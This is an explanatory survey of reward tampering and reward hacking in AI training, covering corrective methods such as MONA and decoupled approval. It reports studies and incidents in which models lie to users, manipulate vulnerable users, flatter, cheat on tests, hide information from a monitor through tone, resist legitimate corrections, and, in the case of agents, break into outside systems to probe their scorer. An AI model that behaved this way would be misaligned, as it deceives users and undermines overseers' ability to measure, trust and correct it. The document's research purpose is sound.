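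When richer feedback is unavailable, the agent can optimise less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random from the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt, and at least 32 states exceed a threshold of about 0.97. The agent then picks the corrupt state at most about 3% of the time, and its average regret is at most 0.06. But if only one honest state scored that high, the agent would pick the corrupt state half the time.

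### Two places to tamper

The corrupt-reward model does not distinguish between a misled scoring program and a rewritten one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two using causal influence diagrams, which have nodes for the agent's actions, its utility and other variables, and arrows showing what affects what. The agent can have an instrumental control incentive over a variable, meaning a reason to control it to increase utility, only if a path of arrows leads from an action through that variable to the utility.

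Suppose the household assistant has a camera, and a program scores the images. The diagram then contains these paths:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{action}\to\text{floor}\to\text{image}\to\text{reward}\\
&\text{action}\to\text{image}\to\text{reward}\\
&\text{action}\to\text{scoring program}\to\text{reward}
\end{aligned}$$

The designers intend the assistant to raise its reward by cleaning the floor. If it instead holds a photograph in front of the camera, it changes the image without changing the floor, and so tampers with the reward function's input. If it edits the program so that a dirty floor scores 1, it tampers with the reward function itself.

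Removing the incentive for one kind of tampering can leave the incentive for the other. If the assistant scores every future with today's program, it gains nothing by editing the program, but the photograph still gets a full score. If it instead scores the floor as represented in its model of the world, as Hibbard proposed, the photograph doesn't raise the score, but the assistant may still gain by changing how it will score floors tomorrow. Everitt and colleagues describe design principles for each kind of tampering and argue that a combination can stop both from being instrumental goals.

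Scoring every future with today's program can also make the assistant resist a legitimate correction. If the owner wants to add a penalty for noise, today's program scores the change as a loss, because it doesn't count noise and a quieter assistant would clean less.

### Ignoring effects that run through the human

A causal diagram can also include the owner's preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a variable delicate if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. One of their examples is people's political beliefs, since a designer might have no right to decide which beliefs an AI system should encourage.

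Their method leaves the world unchanged but computes the agent's utility as if its actions could not affect the delicate variable. Let $Z$ be that variable, and let $Z_{\bar a}$ be the value it would have had if the agent had taken a default action $\bar a$. The agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,Z_{\bar a})\big].$$

The action has its usual effects on everything else, while $Z$ follows the course it would have taken under the default.

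In the dusty house example, where the default is to do nothing, this objective scores the soothing talks by the preferences the owner would have had without hearing them. The assistant therefore cleans, as it did under natural shifts reward.

However, an agent that ignores an effect may still cause it. Suppose a new spray cuts the penalty for cleaning from 0.1 to 0.05, but its scent gradually makes the owner indifferent to dust. The assistant evaluates cleaning by the preferences she would have if she had never smelled the spray, so cleaning is worth 0.95 with the spray and 0.9 without it. The assistant therefore uses the spray every evening. It gains nothing from changing her preferences, but it has no reason to avoid changing them either.

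Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may systematically affect the delicate variable as a side effect, so the method is safe only if the variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and are influenced from many directions. Proving stability remains an open problem. A recommendation system that chooses what millions of people see could push many of them in the same direction without any incentive to do so.

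The objective is also hard to compute, because nobody can observe what the owner would have wanted under the default action once the assistant has done something else. Experiments alone generally cannot determine this for effects that unfold over more than one step. The agent also needs a causal model of how people change, and if the talks have no effect on the owner in that model, the objective will treat her new tolerance of dust as her own.

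### Decoupled approval

A person can rate how much she approves of each action instead of rewarding outcomes, and the agent can learn to take the actions with the highest approval. It then has no reason to plan for later ratings, but it may still tamper with the current one. Suppose the owner's approval is 0.9 for cleaning and 0 for taping the button, but taping adds 1 to the rating the system records that evening. The recorded rating is then 0.9 for cleaning and 1 for taping, so the assistant learns to tape.

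Decoupled approval fixes this by asking for feedback on an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes. While the assistant is taping, the system might ask the owner to rate cleaning. If the assistant tapes on half of the evenings, the tape adds 0.5 to the average rating of each action. Cleaning then averages 1.4 and taping 0.5, so cleaning keeps its lead of 0.9 and the assistant learns to clean. The method fails if the tampering can depend on the question, for instance if the assistant rewrites the record to raise only the ratings of taping.

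Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested agents trained with decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated environment built for studying tampering. They compared these agents with otherwise identical ones that asked for feedback on their current action, to separate the effect of decoupling from that of short-sighted training. They also tested standard reinforcement learning with a penalty from a network they had trained to detect tampering. Unlike decoupling, this penalty requires labelled examples of tampering, so someone must already know what tampering looks like.

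### MONA

A short-sighted agent cannot do much if each useful action pays off only later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, supply the missing foresight through the overseer. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At step $i$, the agent learns to take the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards do not count.

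Suppose the household assistant's tape is in the garage. An ordinary reinforcement learner that fetches the tape and uses it once will credit the trip for the lit buttons that follow. Under MONA, the reward for the trip depends only on how useful the owner thinks it is, and she sees no use for tape. So the assistant has no incentive to learn the trick, even if she would never have detected it. But if the tape is already on the table, using it takes a single step, and MONA offers no protection.

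In the causal diagram for MONA, an action can affect the agent's utility through the current state, reward and approval, but not through later ones. The agent therefore has no incentive to act now to make later tampering possible. It still has an incentive to mislead the person whose approval it is about to receive.

Farquhar and colleagues tested sensor tampering in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, but the designers value a second box at −1. An agent that blocks the camera can push in both boxes. Doing this in 20 steps would earn 1.80, although its true value would be −0.20, while pushing in one box in 8 steps would earn 0.92. The agent blocked the camera when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but pushed in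 only one box when trained with MONA.

The approval in this experiment came from a program that already knew how to do the task properly. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without tampering at some planning horizons. To choose such a horizon, designers would need to know roughly how many steps the tampering takes. In a version where blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, longer horizons were safe.

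In two other experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, worked on two-step tasks. In one, it wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on tests the researchers had held back. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so it would have room to improve, and they believe this affected what it tried.

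The other task was to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$. The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored more by describing applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never penalised it. This is weaker evidence about evading monitors than it seems. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed it through tone instead, probably because it tended not to mention nationality even before training.

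The researchers also tried an auction game in which they expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two agents to collude. The agents explored collusion but never settled on it, so the game could not be used to test whether MONA prevents collusion. The successful comparisons all come from settings where ordinary training produces the fault.

MONA gives up whatever reward depends on plans that the overseer cannot appreciate in advance. In the loan task, the designers wanted to lose that reward, but in other tasks MONA would also lose good plans. For example, the Go program AlphaGo made a move in 2016 that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant, and MONA would probably not have taught it that move. MONA would lose nothing if the overseer's approval correctly predicted the value of each action under the best policy, but an overseer who could predict that would hardly need the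 agent's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

The protection also depends on how the overseer arrives at her approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of methods, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer judges an action | How the protection can fail |
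|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help her finish the task herself | She is misled about the action, though the agent is limited to plans she could carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | Her forecast is mistaken |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team | The forecasters foresee a trick that pays and do not mention it |
| Finishes the task herself and looks at the reward | The agent nudges her into completing a trick |
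| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and looks at the reward | The agent uses any trick that works in the simulator |

They tested a method that bases approval on results. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and its reward served as approval for the summary. The trained model soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, and the frozen copy's decisions changed accordingly. The training was still short-sighted, but the approval now reflected what the trick would achieve.

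Even with sound approval, designers must keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. If the agent writes a whole program in one step, it can hide an entire trick inside it. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and MONA would not prevent this.

Removing an incentive also does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent may take the first step of a trick because that step looks useful by itself, or it may have learned to tamper in earlier training. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues started from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed the habit about as quickly as it taught a new agent the task. This worked only because the agent kept blocking the camera during training and received low approval for it. MONA would not have corrected an agent that blocked the camera only after training.

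## What trained systems do with their feedback channels

In Camera Dropbox, the designers gave the agent a camera to block. Companies that train language models unintentionally create a similar opportunity when they reward models for good ratings and for passing automatic tests, because ratings and tests can both be wrong. Trained models often exploit these errors, but it is much less clear why.

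### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Developers can collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free, which makes training on them directly attractive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when some users reward bad answers. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. An algorithm then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated with the updated model.

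The simulated users discussed personal problems with a therapy-style chatbot, asked an assistant to book a trip, asked whether they should try something harmful, or raised political questions. When all the users gave exploitable ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. The booking assistant told users that a booking had gone through when its tool had returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and rated the lie highly, much as Lang and colleagues' evaluator prefers a log that leaves out the failures.

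Few people would reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users exploitable. The background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not reveal who was gullible.

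To see why so few users are enough, suppose 2% rate encouragement at 0.9 and sound advice at 0.3, while the rest rate encouragement at 0.1 and sound advice at 0.8.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.790 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.116 |
| Encouragement for the 2%, sound advice for the rest | 0.802 |

Targeting the 2% adds only 0.012 to the average, but it loses nothing with the other users, so no rating counts against it.

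Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. First, they mixed standard safety data into the training. The model did better on safety tests, but its harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Second, they had a separate language model judge the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the assistant went from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them, a form of manipulation that is harder to detect.

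Public tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no worse than the original. This is to be expected from Santos-Grueiro's theorem, since general tests rarely include users who trigger the behaviour.

The study shows that flawed ratings can produce targeted manipulation without an attacker or any instruction to deceive. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers chose the users' weaknesses. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic, but they found similar effects in larger models from another family. They trained the models to look only one or two messages ahead, and attempts at longer horizons were unstable. Short-sighted training, which MONA relies on, therefore does not protect against manipulation when flattery is rewarded immediately.

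The study gives less insight into the model's goals. When the researchers let the model reason in private before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. It was often willing to deceive users for what it described as their own good. But such written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the reply, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent.

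Competition for approval can have a similar effect. IBM's *When AI competes, truth may become a bargaining chip* describes a Stanford study in which pairs of models wrote sales pitches, political messages and social media posts for a simulated audience. The researchers then trained the models on the winning texts. In the sales task, success rose by 6.3% and deceptive claims by 14%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, although the researchers had told the models to keep to the facts. These are relative increases, so the 188.6% rise could reflect a low initial rate of disinformation.

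### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI had first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

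Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to trust the users. The user trial measured much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, so flattery could raise scores on both.

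Unlike Williams and colleagues' experiment, the incident involved real users, but it was not a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not report the effect of the ratings alone. The incident also does not show that GPT-4o was trying to get good ratings, since on Turner's view training could have made it more agreeable without giving it that goal.

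### Three explanations for the same behaviour

Reward hacking is when a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose the household assistant tapes down its button after months of training. It may do so from habit, because taping earned reward in the past. It may have a goal about the score, like candidate B. Or it may want to do its job but have poor judgment about what the job permits. All three explanations fit the taped button, but they predict different behavior in other situations.

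| Explanation | When nobody is scoring | When the scorer and the user want opposite things |
|---|---|---|
| Learned habit | Repeats the trick if the situation resembles training | Does whatever it did in training |
| Goal about the score | Has no reason to use the trick | Follows the scorer |
| Goal about the task, with poor judgment | May still cut corners to finish | Follows the user, as it understands the request |

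These predictions are rough, because a habit can depend on signs that a scorer is present, and a single system may have a mix of habits and goals. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that sufficiently capable planners will have a goal about the score, while habits are more likely on Turner's view. A model may also have learned what "finishing the task" means from the tests it had to pass, which would make a goal about the task hard to separate from a goal about the score.

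### Cheating on tests

Developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train many models on tasks that a program can check automatically, such as making code pass a set of tests. Flattery doesn't affect the program's checks, but they can miss some errors.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found an early sign that cheating depends on how much information a model has about its scorer. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and over 43 times as often on another, where it could see the whole scoring program. This may have made cheating easier or suggested the idea, but METR notes that these tasks may also have been harder. Either a goal about the score or a habit triggered by seeing scoring code would explain the difference.

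The problem also occurs outside coding. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings, five unrelated to coding, in which a model can score highly by doing something unintended. Every model tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings, and training models to reason by reinforcement learning made it substantially more common.

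However, reward hacking does not appear in every training run. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers could not produce high rates of it in any run that was feasible to study. The gap between the rewards from an insecure checker and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts that the insecure checker had wrongly passed, so an undeserved score does not prove that a system cheated, let alone that it wanted to.

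By 2026 cheating had become common enough to interfere with measurement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how METR treated the attempts to cheat:

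| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. A run in which the model cheated does not show whether it could have done the work honestly, so the lowest estimate may understate its skill. This is Mindermann and Armstrong's problem again, because the observer is unsure of both the model's goal and its ability.

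METR also believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat. That would make sense both if a model misunderstood what the task allowed and if it was pursuing a high score, since a score-seeking model would respond to a warning that cheating counts as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI attributes the misbehaviour partly to the model being too eager to finish its task, which is the poor-judgment explanation.

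METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report, though METR says it did not change its conclusions after their review.

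### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way to test whether a model has a goal about its score is to change what it believes its grader wants and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader's preferences cause its behaviour.

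They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, these described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Then both copies wrote programs. Let $r(G_f,U_{\neg f})$ be how often a copy uses feature $f$ if it has learned that the grader prefers $f$ and users prefer the opposite. The measure is

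$$\text{grader gap}=r(G_f,U_{\neg f})-r(G_{\neg f},U_f).$$

If the copies used list comprehensions 70% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap. A test with only one copy would be harder to interpret, because the model might use more list comprehensions either because it assumed that users wanted them too or because it had just read so much about them.

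Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several stages of a capabilities-only training run for o3, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late stages. When users opposed OpenAI's leadership or a fictional law instead of the grader, the gaps stayed near zero. This suggests that the model had not simply become more responsive to any preference it read about.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. By a late stage of training, its honesty had also come to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The forum post *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar trend, in which a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as training went on.

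To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues used models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack. The trained version's gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model that Redwood had trained to reward-hack, but that had learned to do so less strongly, changed much less. Using the measure, the researchers also identified which authority each of three other models had learned to please.

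A fixed habit does not easily explain these results, because both copies had the same training history until they read the invented documents. A goal about the user's task does not explain them well either, because the documents described what users wanted. But the method does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval as an end from one that seeks it as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues do not make this distinction. The o3 results also come from before safety training, so they don't show how a released model would behave.

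The trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This suggests that RLVR alone is not always enough to produce it, though one attempt on a different model doesn't refute the original finding.

### Misbehaviour that depends on being graded

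Researchers at Anthropic tested how far reward hacking spreads by training a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes the result, which the researchers published in August 2026 and nicknamed Hacker Opus. The model cheated on many kinds of graded task, but without a grader it was no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot and resisted attempts to persuade it to escape onto the internet. It would do such things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

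This is narrower than the effect that Owain Evans and colleagues found in 2025, when a model they had trained to write insecure code began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Hacker Opus's behavior depended on whether a task was graded, even if the task had nothing to do with programming. A goal about the score would produce this pattern, because a model with that goal gains nothing when there is no grader. Astral Codex Ten instead describes a separate personality for graded tasks, which is closer to a habit triggered by signs of grading. Both explanations predict what the researchers saw. Because the researchers deliberately chose bad environments, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect.

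### The agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher investigated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had accidentally received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

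The agents soon worked out the test's answers, but they believed that the scorer would also read the record of each agent's work and reject any answer obtained improperly. They therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to make their records look legitimate. METR concludes that the attack grew out of these efforts and seemed mainly aimed at understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers.

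As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents feared, so their existing answers would have passed. Someone who knew how the scorer worked, but not what the agents believed about it, could not have explained the attack. De Font-Reaulx's example of Ben and the anchovies raises the same difficulty.

The agents' reasoning is evidence against explaining the attack as a narrow habit or a misunderstanding of the rules. They coordinated new projects over several days, which a narrow habit could not produce, although training may have given them a general habit of persistence. They also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They may still have wanted to complete those tasks and given the rules too little weight. But faking a legitimate solution does not help an agent find a real one, and is mainly useful for persuading a scorer.

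A goal about the agents' own scores does not explain all of their behavior either. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. Some of these already expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they had little to lose, but that alone does not explain why they helped. In *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs* (November 2026), Redwood Research concludes that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to reward-hack because it raises their score, and that recent models also care about raising the scores of agents working alongside them.

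The evidence about motives has limits. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that METR's team relied heavily on AI systems to analyse them, and it describes those systems as often unreliable. A small share of the agents' activity was missing from the data. The doubt that Williams and colleagues raised also applies to the agents' written reasoning, though in this case the agents' actions over several days fit what they wrote.

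A model that reliably seeks high scores may want them only so that its developers leave its other goals alone. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible to it and carry different risks. As long as high scores protect a model from retraining, a model that values scores and one that wants to avoid retraining will both pursue them. Testers could tell the two apart only if the model believed that a high score would lead to retraining.
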